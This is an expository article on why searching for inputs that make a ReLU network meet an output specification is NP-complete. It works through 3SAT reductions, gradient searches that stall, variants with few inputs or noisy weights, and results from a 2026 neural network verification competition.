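# The hardness of searching for inputs that make a neural network produce a specified output

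## Evaluating a network and searching for an input: the two tasks compared

Input search is the task of finding an input for which a neural network's output meets a stated condition. Ordinarily, a person already has an input, such as a photograph, and uses the network to get an output, such as a label. This takes little computation. Input search can be much harder. In some cases, every known method fails, even on networks with a single layer of very simple units, yet quite crude search programs often succeed within seconds.

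Testers care about this because they look for failures by searching for inputs. Many networks serve as a *policy*, a learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, describes such networks as controllers that choose an action in a given state. Suppose a policy sets a car's brakes from the car's speed and the distance to an obstacle, and a tester wants to know whether it ever releases the brakes just short of the obstacle. Finding one speed and distance at which it does so answers the question. Searching for a month without finding any leaves some uncertainty, and how much depends on the network and the search.

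### One pass forward

A feedforward network is a stack of layers through which numbers move in one direction. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. In a network of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, that function is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer usually outputs its sums without applying the function.

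Evaluating the network means doing this arithmetic layer by layer. A fully connected network uses each weight exactly once, and no step involves a choice or a guess, so doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the work. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units takes a million multiplications, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

Here is a network small enough for pencil and paper, with one input and two ReLUs:

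f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2)

At x = 1.5 the first ReLU gives 0.5. The second gives 0, because 1.5 − 2 is negative. So f(1.5) = 0.5.

### The same network in reverse

The search task is to find every x for which f(x) is at least 0.8. This condition is the *output specification*. For larger networks it is usually a set of linear inequalities on the outputs, for example that the score for "dog" is at least the score for "cat". An input that meets the specification is a *witness*. Testers normally also restrict which inputs they allow. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses the name REACH for the yes-or-no question of whether any allowed input meets the output specification.

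Finding x is awkward because the formula for f depends on which ReLUs are on, and we don't know which are on until we know x. The solution is to guess an *activation pattern*, which records whether each ReLU is on (its sum is zero or more) or off. With the pattern fixed, each ReLU outputs either its weighted sum or zero, so the whole network is a linear function and we can solve for x with school algebra.

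| ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(x − 2) | Where this happens | f(x) there | Inputs with f(x) ≥ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x < 1 | 0 | none |
| on | off | 1 ≤ x < 2 | x − 1 | 1.8 ≤ x < 2 |
| on | on | x ≥ 2 | 3 − x | 2 ≤ x ≤ 2.2 |
| off | on | nowhere | – | none |

The witnesses are therefore the numbers from 1.8 to 2.2. Running the network on 2.1, for example, gives 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which confirms that 2.1 is a witness.

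Each ReLU has two states, so a network with n of them has up to 2^n patterns to try. Some patterns may never occur; the last row of the table above is empty because no number is both below 1 and above 2. For one layer of m ReLUs with d inputs and weights that avoid special coincidences, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the number of patterns that occur as the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d). Two ReLUs and one input give 1 + 2 = 3, as in the table. With 300 ReLUs and five inputs, the sum is about 20 billion, which a computer can work with. With 300 ReLUs and 300 or more inputs, all 2^300 patterns occur, about 2 × 10^90. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels already has 3,072 inputs.

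Hanin and Rolnick proved that depth usually does not greatly increase the number of patterns in networks with random weights, although it could in principle. The average number of patterns in these networks has an upper limit that does not depend on depth and grows roughly as the number of ReLUs raised to the number of inputs. When they trained networks on handwritten digits and counted patterns on flat slices through the input space, training barely changed the count. The limit is helpful for a policy that observes five numbers, but much less so for images, which have many more inputs and therefore a much larger exponent.

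### Quick to check, slow to rule out

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. Here, that length is the number of digits needed to write down the network and the specifications. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. Deciding whether a given ReLU network's output at a given input is at least some threshold, as in "Is f(1.5) at least 0.8?", is in P.

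NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. REACH belongs to NP because a witness is such evidence, and checking it takes one run of the network. Sälzer and Lange proved that whenever witnesses exist, at least one has few enough digits to count as short. The right activation pattern would also serve as evidence. Once the pattern is known, the remaining task is linear programming, which means satisfying a list of linear inequalities and takes polynomial time, so the difficulty lies in finding the pattern.

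A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. REACH for ReLU networks is NP-complete, since a network can encode a logic formula. A polynomial-time algorithm for REACH would therefore yield one for every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the question of whether P equals NP, which nobody has settled.

The engineer with the braking policy would like to hear that *no* allowed input meets the specification. This is a claim about all allowed inputs, and each run of the network checks only one. Claims of this form make up the class coNP, in which every false claim can be refuted by a single witness that is quick to check. No one knows a form of evidence that is short for every true claim. Bollig proves, for a broader language of statements about ReLU networks, that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete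 and deciding whether no such input exists is coNP-complete.

The asymmetry shapes the rules of the yearly contest for neural network verifiers, the programs that try to settle such questions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a program reporting a witness must supply the input, and the organisers then run the network on it themselves, ignoring any output the program attached. If two programs disagree, the burden of proof is on the one that reports a witness. A program that reports "none exists" supplies no comparable evidence, though the organisers would like to require checkable proofs of such reports in the longer term.

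### Three meanings of "hard"

People who call input search hard may have quite different claims in mind.

NP-completeness is a form of *worst-case hardness*. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm answers REACH correctly for every network and every specification. An algorithm could still answer it quickly for nearly every network anyone has built. The two-ReLU network is an instance of REACH, and a table with four rows was enough to solve it.

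*Average-case hardness* is a stronger claim. It requires an efficient way to generate random instances that are typically hard to solve. Cryptography needs average-case hardness because an encryption scheme with a few unbreakable keys and many weak ones would leave most users unprotected. Whether worst-case hardness in NP would imply average-case hardness is an open problem, and the survey *Average-Case Complexity* has a chapter on the relation between the two and cryptography. So the NP-completeness of REACH does not by itself imply that the bad inputs of an ordinary trained policy are hard to find.

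In the remaining sense, which is practical, *the search methods now in use fail within a given budget*. One benchmark in the 2026 contest comes from a trial in which its proposer ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that went on to win, on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, with 1,000 seconds for each. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, with a share of 1.3% for one classifier and 14.3% for another. Another benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' report shows that such failures need not have much to do with the function a network computes. A tool named Relusplitter rewrites a network as one that gives the same output for every input, and so has the same witnesses, but is harder to verify. Failure in this sense depends on the search program, the time limit and how the network is written down, so a better program may later succeed.

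### How a search can end

A search either finds a witness, proves that none exists, or stops without doing either. A *complete verifier* is a program that, given enough time, always ends with a witness or a proof. Random testing can find a witness but cannot prove that none exists.

A network from Bollig's notes shows the difference. It has two inputs, a and b, and three ReLUs:

y = 0.24·ReLU(0.33a + 0.2b) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1a + 1.13b) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03a − 1.03b) + 0.07

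Bollig compares this network with one that computes the larger of two numbers exactly, and remarks that it is less clear what this one computes. In his three sample runs, the output is close to the larger input: (3, 2) gives 3.049, (4, 9) gives 9.026 and (4, 93) gives 92.79. Suppose a tester allows inputs between 0 and 100 and searches for an output of 101 or more, which an exact maximum could never produce. The input (100, 0) is a witness, with an output of 107.9. The middle ReLU is on in all three sample runs, but this overshoot happens only when it is off, which requires the first input to be more than 11.3 times the second.

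The witnesses fill about 0.23% of the square of allowed inputs, so 300 random draws miss them about half the time. Gradient search, which changes the input step by step in the direction given by the network's derivatives, can also miss them. From (4, 9), for example, it climbs to (0, 100), where the output is 99.79, and stays there however long it runs.

If the target is raised to 110, no witness exists. A tester can prove this by solving the linear problem for each of the three activation patterns that occur on the square, since the highest output in any of them is 107.9. But 300 failed draws look the same whether the target is 101, which has a witness, or 110, which has none. They show only that the inputs tried miss the target. Proving that no witness exists also requires an argument about the inputs that were not tried.

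On real benchmarks, finding a witness is much easier than proving that none exists. The main track of the 2026 contest had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found witnesses for 1,182 and proved that none exists for 1,982. It left nearly all of the other 209 unanswered and got the rest wrong. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that runs a gradient search and then makes one quick attempt at a proof, found 1,007 witnesses but only 544 proofs.

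Some programs report "none exists" just because their search found nothing. SobolBox, another entry, samples inputs, refines the promising ones, and gives that report if the outputs it has reached appear to rule out a witness. Its developer calls these reports "high-confidence but unsound", which seems fair. The scoring discourages the practice by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. But the organisers cannot always catch a wrong answer, because for most questions nobody knows the true answer in advance. The team behind α,β-CROWN therefore contributed a benchmark, SoundnessBench, in which they planted witnesses that gradient search has trouble finding, so that a verifier that reports "none exists" on one of those questions is certainly wrong.

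How much we can learn from a search that finds nothing varies considerably across the cases that follow: a network that encodes a logic formula, variants of the problem with few inputs or noisy weights, an aircraft collision-avoidance policy, image classifiers, language models, prompts and triggers known in advance to exist, a trigger that requires factoring a large number, a Go program, and a story writer.

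## A network that encodes a logic formula: why input search is NP-complete

A small ReLU network can encode a logic formula so that finding an input that produces a specified output amounts to solving the formula. This is why REACH is NP-complete. The network is also simple enough that we can follow a gradient search on it by hand and see where the search gets stuck.

In REACH, the limits on the inputs are also linear inequalities, and together they form the *input specification*. All the inequalities in both specifications must hold. Every weight, bias and coefficient is a rational number, but the inputs can be any real numbers that satisfy the input specification.

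The logic problem is called 3SAT. Its variables are either true or false. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, a *clause* joins three literals with "or", and a formula joins clauses with "and". 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange use this example, with four variables and three clauses:

(x0 or x1 or x2) and (not x0 or x1 or not x2) and (not x1 or x2 or x3)

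One solution makes x1 and x3 true and the other two variables false. x1 satisfies the first two clauses, and x3 satisfies the last. Four variables have only 16 assignments, so trying them all is quick, but 100 variables have 2^100, or about 10^30.

Computer scientists have known since the early 1970s that 3SAT is NP-complete. To prove the same of REACH, we have to show that REACH is in NP and that a polynomial-time procedure can translate any 3SAT formula into an instance of REACH.

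### A proof that needed repair

The first proof that input search is NP-complete appeared in an appendix to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an algorithm for verifying an aircraft collision-avoidance policy. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt the result but found a gap in each half of the proof. They repaired both gaps and extended their paper the following year.

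To show that REACH is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it. But inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. For example, the two-ReLU network in the previous section has the witness √3.5, about 1.87, and nobody can write out all its digits. The argument works only if every "yes" instance also has a witness short enough to check in polynomial time, which Katz and colleagues did not show.

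The other gap was in the translation from 3SAT. Katz and colleagues built the network from *gadgets*, small pieces that each do one logical job. The gadget for a clause computes

1 − ReLU(1 − s)

where s is the sum of the clause's three literals, and a negated variable counts as 1 − x. If every input is 0 (false) or 1 (true), the gadget outputs 1 for a true clause and 0 for a false one. The network adds up these outputs, and the output specification requires the total to equal the number of clauses.

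This construction can fail when inputs are fractions. For example, there are eight clauses that contain x0, x1 and x2, each either plain or negated. No assignment makes all eight true, since every assignment makes exactly one of them false. But if all three inputs are 1/2, every literal equals 1/2, every clause sums to 1.5, and all eight gadgets output 1. The input specification cannot exclude 1/2, because any list of linear inequalities that allows both 0 and 1 also allows everything between them. The network itself therefore has to check that its inputs are 0 or 1.

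Katz and colleagues added a gadget for this purpose. It uses a very small number ε and computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, and claimed that for x between 0 and 1 this happens only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. In fact it happens for every x in that range, because the gadget outputs ε at 0 and 1, smaller values near them, and exactly 0 in between. With ε = 0.01, for example, an input of 0.5 gives 0 and passes. The translation would therefore turn the eight clauses above into a network with a witness, although the formula has no solution.

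Sälzer and Lange replaced the gadget with

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

and required the result to be exactly 0. The two ReLUs together give the distance between x and 1/2, so the result is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. While their paper was in preparation for print, Katz and colleagues published an extended version of their own, which repaired the gadget in a slightly different way but still had no argument about the length of witnesses. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska had offered another proof in 2018, and it too ran into trouble when it used real numbers as truth values.

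### Why REACH is in NP

Sälzer and Lange avoid the problem of endless digits by guessing the activation pattern instead of the input. The procedure has three steps.

1. Guess, for each ReLU, whether it is on or off. This takes one bit per ReLU.
2. Write down a linear program with a variable for every input and for the output of every unit. Suppose a ReLU has weighted sum z and output y. If the guess is "on", add z ≥ 0 and y = z. If it is "off", add z ≤ 0 and y = 0. For a unit without a ReLU, add y = z. Then add both specifications.
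3. Solve the linear program, which takes polynomial time.

For the network f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) with the target 0.8, guessing that the first ReLU is on and the second is off gives the constraints x − 1 ≥ 0, y1 = x − 1, x − 2 ≤ 0, y2 = 0 and y1 − 2·y2 ≥ 0.8. The solutions are the values of x from 1.8 to 2.

The equations reproduce what each unit does, so any solution of the linear program describes a real run of the network, and its x is a witness. Conversely, if a witness exists, running the network on it turns some ReLUs on and others off, and the linear program for that pattern has at least this run as a solution. So some guess succeeds exactly when a witness exists. The linear program is not much larger than the network and the specifications together, so checking a guess takes polynomial time, as NP requires.

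The same proof closes the gap that Katz and colleagues left. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it also has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. For example, the witness √3.5 has the pattern "on, off", and the linear program for that pattern also has the solution 2, which takes one digit to write. In 2021 Sälzer and Lange wrote that they knew of no argument that short witnesses always exist. In their extended version they derived such an argument from their proof, so an NP algorithm can guess an input and run the network.

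The proof extends beyond ReLUs to any activation function made up of finitely many straight pieces, because the procedure can guess which piece each unit is on. Sälzer and Lange point out that this includes the usual layers of convolutional networks, the standard design for images. The proof also allows specifications that contain "or", since the procedure can guess which alternative holds.

### Networks with few ReLUs

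It follows that REACH is solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because an algorithm can try every pattern instead of guessing one. With 20 ReLUs, it has to solve at most 2^20 linear programs, a little over a million, however many inputs and linear units the network has. The time to solve each one grows polynomially with the size of the network.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Without them, a network computes a linear function plus a constant, so the search can be solved with a single linear program. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that a range of verification questions is in P for such networks.

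### From a formula to one hidden layer

The remaining half of the proof is the translation from 3SAT. Sälzer and Lange's first repaired network has several layers, but they later compress it into one hidden layer with a single output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network has n inputs and computes

N(x) = Σ [ReLU(1/2 − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − 1/2)] − Σ ReLU(1 − s_j)

The first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses, where s_j is again the sum of the three literals in clause j. The network has 2n + m ReLUs. The input specification restricts every input to between 0 and 1, and the output specification is N(x) = n/2.

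The two ReLUs for a variable add up to the distance between x_i and 1/2, which is at most 1/2 and reaches 1/2 only when x_i is 0 or 1. All n variables together therefore contribute at most n/2. The clauses can only subtract from this total. A clause's ReLU outputs 0 if its literals sum to at least 1, and a positive number otherwise.

So the output never exceeds n/2. It equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause subtracts anything. For such inputs, a clause subtracts nothing exactly when at least one of its literals is true. The witnesses are therefore exactly the solutions of the formula.

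Writing the network down takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for REACH would also solve 3SAT in polynomial time. The two ReLUs for a variable indicate which side of 1/2 the input is on, so guessing their activation pattern amounts to guessing whether the variable is true or false.

### The example formula as a network

The formula at the start of this section has four variables and three clauses, which gives 8 + 3 = 11 ReLUs and a target output of 2. After simplification, the ReLUs for the three clauses are

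- ReLU(1 − x0 − x1 − x2) for (x0 or x1 or x2)
- ReLU(x0 − x1 + x2 − 1) for (not x0 or x1 or not x2)
- ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3) for (not x1 or x2 or x3)

At (0, 1, 0, 1), the solution given earlier, each input differs from 1/2 by 1/2, so the outputs of the eight variable ReLUs add up to 2. The weighted sums in the clause ReLUs are 0, −2 and 0, so all three output 0. The network's output is therefore 2, and the input is a witness.

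At (0, 0, 0, 0) the variable ReLUs also add up to 2, but the first clause is false, so its ReLU outputs 1. The other two clause ReLUs output 0, so the network outputs 2 − 1 = 1. At any input of zeros and ones, the output is 2 minus the number of false clauses. Each clause is false for two of the 16 assignments, and no assignment makes two clauses false, so ten of the 16 are witnesses.

These ten points are the only witnesses, and a random draw of four real numbers will practically never hit one exactly. But a search only has to come close. If each clause has three different variables, we can turn any input with an output above n/2 − 1 into a witness by rounding each number to the nearer of 0 and 1.

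To prove this, suppose rounding made some clause false. Let D be the total distance that rounding moves the inputs, and D′ the part of that distance from the clause's three variables. Before rounding, the variable ReLUs add up to n/2 − D. The clause's literals sum to 0 after rounding, so before rounding they sum to at most D′, and the clause subtracts at least 1 − D′. The output before rounding was therefore at most n/2 − D − (1 − D′), which is at most n/2 − 1 because D ≥ D′.

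If the formula has no solution, the network's output therefore never exceeds n/2 − 1. In the example, a search that finds an input with an output above 1 has effectively found a solution to the formula.

### A gradient search that stalls

Suppose a gradient search starts from (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), takes small steps that increase the output, and keeps every input between 0 and 1.

| Input | Sum of the variable ReLUs | Subtracted by the clauses | Output |
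|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At the start, all three clause ReLUs are off. All four inputs are below 1/2, so lowering any of them moves it further from 1/2 and raises the output. The search lowers them all at the same rate until they reach 1/3.

When the variables fall just below 1/3, the ReLU for (x0 or x1 or x2) switches on. Lowering x0, x1 or x2 further then leaves the output unchanged, because this ReLU subtracts exactly what the variable ReLUs add. Lowering x3 still raises the output, since x3 is not in that clause. So x3 falls to 0 while the others stay at 1/3, and the output rises to 1.

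The search stalls here. As long as all four inputs are at most 1/2, the variable ReLUs add up to 2 − x0 − x1 − x2 − x3, and the first clause subtracts at least 1 − x0 − x1 − x2. This leaves at most 1 − x3, so no input in this part of the cube has an output above 1. To leave this part, the search would have to raise some input past 1/2, which lowers the output at first. For example, raising x0 from 1/3 to 1/2 lowers the output from 1 to 5/6. Past 1/2 the output rises again and the search could reach the witness (1, 0, 0, 0), but gradient search does not take steps that lower the output.

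Starting at (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) avoids the problem. The output there is also 0.4, but the gradient raises x0 and lowers the other three. All the clause ReLUs stay at 0, and the search moves in a straight line to (1, 0, 0, 0), where the output is 2.

If we keep the four variables but replace the three clauses with the eight clauses on x0, x1 and x2, no assignment can satisfy all eight. The new network has 16 ReLUs and the same target of 2. A search from (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) again turns on only the ReLU for (x0 or x1 or x2), so it follows the same path through the same outputs and stops at 1, which is now the highest output the network can produce. A tester with only the records of these two searches could not tell which network has ten witnesses and which has none.

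Restarts soon find a witness for the first network, because splitting each of the four inputs at its midpoint divides the cube into only 16 parts, and ten of them contain a witness. With 100 variables there are 2^100 parts, and perhaps only one contains a witness. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that picks the right part for every formula.

### Formula networks in the verification contest

The 2026 contest for neural network verifiers included networks of this kind. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark by Edoardo Manino, who generated 100 random 3SAT formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, so that the organisers could catch bugs in the verifiers by comparing their results with known answers. The formulas had between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Manino encoded each formula with n variables and m clauses as a network with one hidden layer of 2n +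 m ReLUs, or 700 at the largest size he allowed. Each network has two outputs, one for the formula and one to check that the inputs are 0 or 1.

Four programs, including the overall winner α,β-CROWN, answered all 100 questions correctly. NNV and N2v each found all 50 witnesses but never proved that no witness exists. SuperSimple, which uses gradient search to look for witnesses, found 34 of the 50 and proved that none exists in 31 of the other cases. The organisers marked 14 of its answers as incorrect.

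The four perfect scores are consistent with NP-completeness, which concerns the worst case. A logic formula with 100 variables is not large, and the hardest formulas of a given size may be much harder than random ones.

### How little structure the hardness needs

Sälzer and Lange show that REACH remains hard under several modest restrictions on the network. The network above has only one hidden layer and one output, and each inequality in its specifications concerns a single number. The hardness doesn't depend on the linear output unit either, because two ReLUs can replace any linear unit, since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

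REACH stays NP-hard even when every ReLU has at most one input with a non-zero weight. Linear units add up the literals of each clause and the output specification constrains these sums, so the network needs ReLUs only to force the inputs to be 0 or 1. If the network may contain only ReLUs, the problem is still NP-hard when every unit has at most two inputs with non-zero weights.

Another possible objection is that the proof relies on special constants such as 1/2, which a trained network is unlikely to contain in just the right places. Sälzer and Lange answer it with a separate, deeper network whose weights and biases take only three values: a negative number −c, zero, and a positive number d. Any rational c and d above zero will do. True and false are then no longer 1 and 0. The gadget that checks an input computes

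d − c·ReLU(−c·x) − c·ReLU(d·x)

and this is zero only when x is 1/c, which stands for true, or −d/c², which stands for false. With c = 2 and d = 3, these values are 0.5 and −0.75.

No single construction by Sälzer and Lange combines all of these restrictions. The network with three weight values has many outputs and more layers. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input and a single output.

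### What this leaves open about trained networks

The hard cases in the proof are networks with weights calculated from a formula. Training sets weights to fit data, and the theorem does not establish whether training tends to produce networks that are hard to search.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves stronger hardness results and leaves this question open too. Verification would be fast if a network had few linear regions and a program could list them easily. But it is unclear what assumptions would guarantee this, or whether networks trained on real data meet them.

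Given their theorem, Katz and colleagues expected their algorithm to do badly in the worst case, but they reported that it often did reasonably well in practice because it could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs during the search. However, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the computation needed in the worst case depends on the number of non-linear units, and that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge.

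Sälzer and Lange are more pessimistic and doubt that anyone will find a practically relevant class of networks and specifications for which REACH takes polynomial time. Their results support this for classes defined by the number of layers, the number of connections or the values of the weights. The results are weaker evidence about trained networks, which may share a property that makes REACH easier but that nobody has yet described.

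There are also questions that REACH cannot express. Sälzer and Lange give the example of a network that classifies X-rays of bones. A tester would like to know whether it ever classifies a fractured bone as healthy, but linear inequalities on pixel brightness are not a workable way to describe the images that show a hairline fracture. The tester can use REACH to check whether a small change to the pixels of one such image alters the network's answer, but not to search all images of hairline fractures. Even a complete verifier could not do that search without a better description of those images.

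## Small changes to the problem: few inputs, noisy weights, rounded numbers and approximate answers

REACH is NP-complete, and it mostly stays hard, with some exceptions, when the problem is changed to resemble those engineers face. A real policy may observe only five numbers. Its weights come from training rather than being chosen to encode a formula. It runs on 32-bit numbers, and an approximate answer would often be good enough. Researchers have worked out how each of these changes affects the hardness.

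### A handful of inputs

When a network has few inputs, a tester can list the activation patterns that occur, each in its own region of the input space, and solve one linear program per region. A network with five inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs has at most about 79 million regions, by Hanin and Rolnick's formula. A computer that solved a million linear programs per second would finish within 80 seconds.

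A second hidden layer of 100 ReLUs can cut each of these regions into another 79 million, and the same computer would then need up to 200 years. With one hidden layer but ten inputs, it would need about seven months. In general, the time grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with d inputs, n ReLUs in each hidden layer, and ℓ layers including the output layer. This is polynomial in n for fixed d and ℓ, but the exponent grows with both, so the search soon becomes impractical. These times are upper limits, and Hanin and Rolnick's result on random weights suggests that ordinary deep networks have far fewer regions.

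Ideally, the number of inputs, d, would affect only a separate factor in the running time. Computer scientists call a problem *fixed-parameter tractable* in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) · N^c, where N is the length of the instance, f is any function and c is a constant that does not depend on d. For example, with d = 10 and N = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2^d · N² steps needs about a billion steps, while one that takes N^d steps needs 10^30.

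*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that input search is very unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs. The problem is W[ℓ−1]-hard for networks with ℓ layers, so one hidden layer is enough for W[1]-hardness. A fixed-parameter algorithm for a W[1]-hard problem would give one for every problem in W[1], which few researchers expect. Each further layer raises the hardness to the next class in the sequence W[1], W[2] and so on, where each class contains the one before.

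A sharper bound follows from the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the unproven but widely used assumption that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) time. The exponent must grow in proportion to n, which rules out a running time such as 2^√n. Under this assumption, no algorithm for input search has an exponent that grows more slowly than d. A better algorithm could still halve the exponent, which would matter in practice, even though the paper calls listing the regions "essentially optimal".

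### Choosing a committee with three inputs

The 3SAT network in the previous section had one input per variable, so it cannot show that the search is hard for networks with few inputs. The new proof needs a problem in which a few numbers can encode a difficult choice. The proof uses a graph problem that amounts to choosing a committee with one member from each of k departments, where every two members have worked together before.

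Suppose there are three departments with two people each. Number the people 1 and 2 in the first department, 4 and 8 in the second, and 13 and 21 in the third. All sums of two of these numbers are different, so a sum identifies a pair. The network has three inputs, one per department, and adds up two kinds of *spikes*, each made from three ReLUs:

- For each person, a spike equals 1 when the department's input is that person's number, and falls to 0 within a distance of 1/8.
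- For each pair from different departments who have worked together, a spike equals 1 when the two departments' inputs add up to the pair's sum, and falls to 0 within a distance of 1/4.

For example, if persons 2 and 4 have worked together, the network has a spike where the first two inputs add up to 6. At the inputs (2, 4, 13), the three people contribute 3 to the output. If all three pairs have worked together, they contribute another 3, and the output is 6. If no valid committee exists, at least one spike is missing for any choice of inputs, so the output never exceeds 5. For k departments, the maximum output is k + k(k−1)/2 if a valid committee exists, and at most one less than that otherwise.

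The network has k inputs no matter how many people work in each department, so the difficulty appears in the exponent of the running time. Gradient search also works poorly on this network, because the output is flat away from the spikes and the derivatives there give no direction to follow.

The search can be hard even with a single input if the network may be deep. One number can hold many choices in its digits. For example, 120745 read in blocks of two digits contains 12, 07 and 45. The proof uses one hidden layer to extract each block and further layers to check the combination. This requires an input with enough digits. If the input is a 32-bit number, a tester can run the network on all 4.3 billion values.

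### A small region to search

Testers often search only a small region, such as the images that differ slightly from one photograph. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer and one output, the problem is still hard on any set of allowed inputs that contains a ball, however small.

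In a network without biases, searching a tiny box around zero for an input that gives a positive output is as hard as searching the whole space. Halving all the inputs halves the output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points as close to zero as we like.

In these networks, however, every ReLU switches at zero, so even the smallest box contains all the switching boundaries. A small box around a photograph may cross far fewer. If only a few ReLUs can switch inside the box, a tester can try every on-off pattern. The theorem does not establish whether few or many ReLUs can switch inside such a box in a trained network.

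### Approximate answers

Finding an estimate of the maximum output within a factor of ten, which might be enough for a tester, is also NP-hard, and the same is true for any other factor. Suppose we subtract 5 from the output of the committee network and pass the result through one more ReLU. The maximum is then 1 if a valid committee exists and 0 if not. An estimate within any factor must be positive in the first case and zero in the second, so we could use it to determine whether a valid committee exists.

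The argument is somewhat artificial because it depends on a maximum of exactly zero. An estimate that could be off by 0.6 in either direction would be useless on this network but acceptable for many purposes. The result for the noise-resistant network described below depends less on such a special case, because that network's maximum is hard to estimate even to within 5%.

Another approximate method is to test a grid of inputs and bound the output between them. This requires an upper bound L on the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest rate at which its output can change as the input moves. If every allowed input lies within a distance r of a tested one, no output can exceed the largest tested output by more than L · r. If the target is above that limit, no allowed input reaches it.

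Computing L exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* reports that approximating it within any factor is NP-hard for networks with two. An upper bound on L is easy to compute, but if it is far above the true value, the grid has to be much finer than necessary. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

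### Noisy weights

Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays hard without special constants such as 1/2, but their networks still repeat the same few values exactly. If small random errors in the weights made the problem easy, it would be reasonable to ignore its hardness for trained networks.

Linear programming provides a precedent. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for it, is very slow on specially constructed examples but fast in practice. Spielman and Teng explained this in 2004 with *smoothed analysis*, which adds a little random noise to the numbers in each instance, averages the running time over the noise, and takes the worst such average over all instances. For the simplex method, this worst average is polynomial.

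Soltanalian (2026) argues in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that complete verification remains hard even when random noise is added to the network's parameters. The paper is a single-author technical report, and Soltanalian acknowledges substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text. It therefore deserves more caution than the older results, although its central construction is easy to check by hand.

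The 3SAT network in the previous section would not work here, because its highest output may be only 1 lower when a formula has no solution, however long the formula is. The effects of noise can add up over all the weights, so in a large network they may exceed 1. Soltanalian therefore needs a difference that grows with the length of the formula.

The new network uses four ReLUs per clause. If a, b and c are the values of the clause's three literals, the clause contributes

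(2/3) · [ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(b − 1/2) + ReLU(c − 1/2)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − 1/3)

| True literals | First three ReLUs, weighted | Fourth ReLU | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each true clause adds 1/3 to the output, and each false clause adds 0. Inputs between 0 and 1 cannot give a higher maximum, because rounding each one to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output. For example, if all inputs are 1/2, each clause contributes −1/6. The highest output for a formula with m clauses is therefore (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can make false.

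A theorem that Håstad published in 2001 implies that it is NP-hard to tell formulas with a solution from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. For 6,000 clauses, the network's maximum is 2,000 for the first kind of formula and at most 1,800 for the second. A target of 1,900 therefore leaves a margin of 100 on either side, or m/60 for m clauses. Estimating the maximum to within 5% is also hard, because such an estimate would be enough to tell 2,000 from 1,800.

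Soltanalian then adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, bounds how far the change in each parameter can move the output at any input, and sums the bounds. For 6,000 clauses, the total shift is at most about 54 on average, well below the margin of 100. Because the total is a sum of many independent errors, it is rarely far from its average. For m clauses, the probability that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% at 64 clauses.

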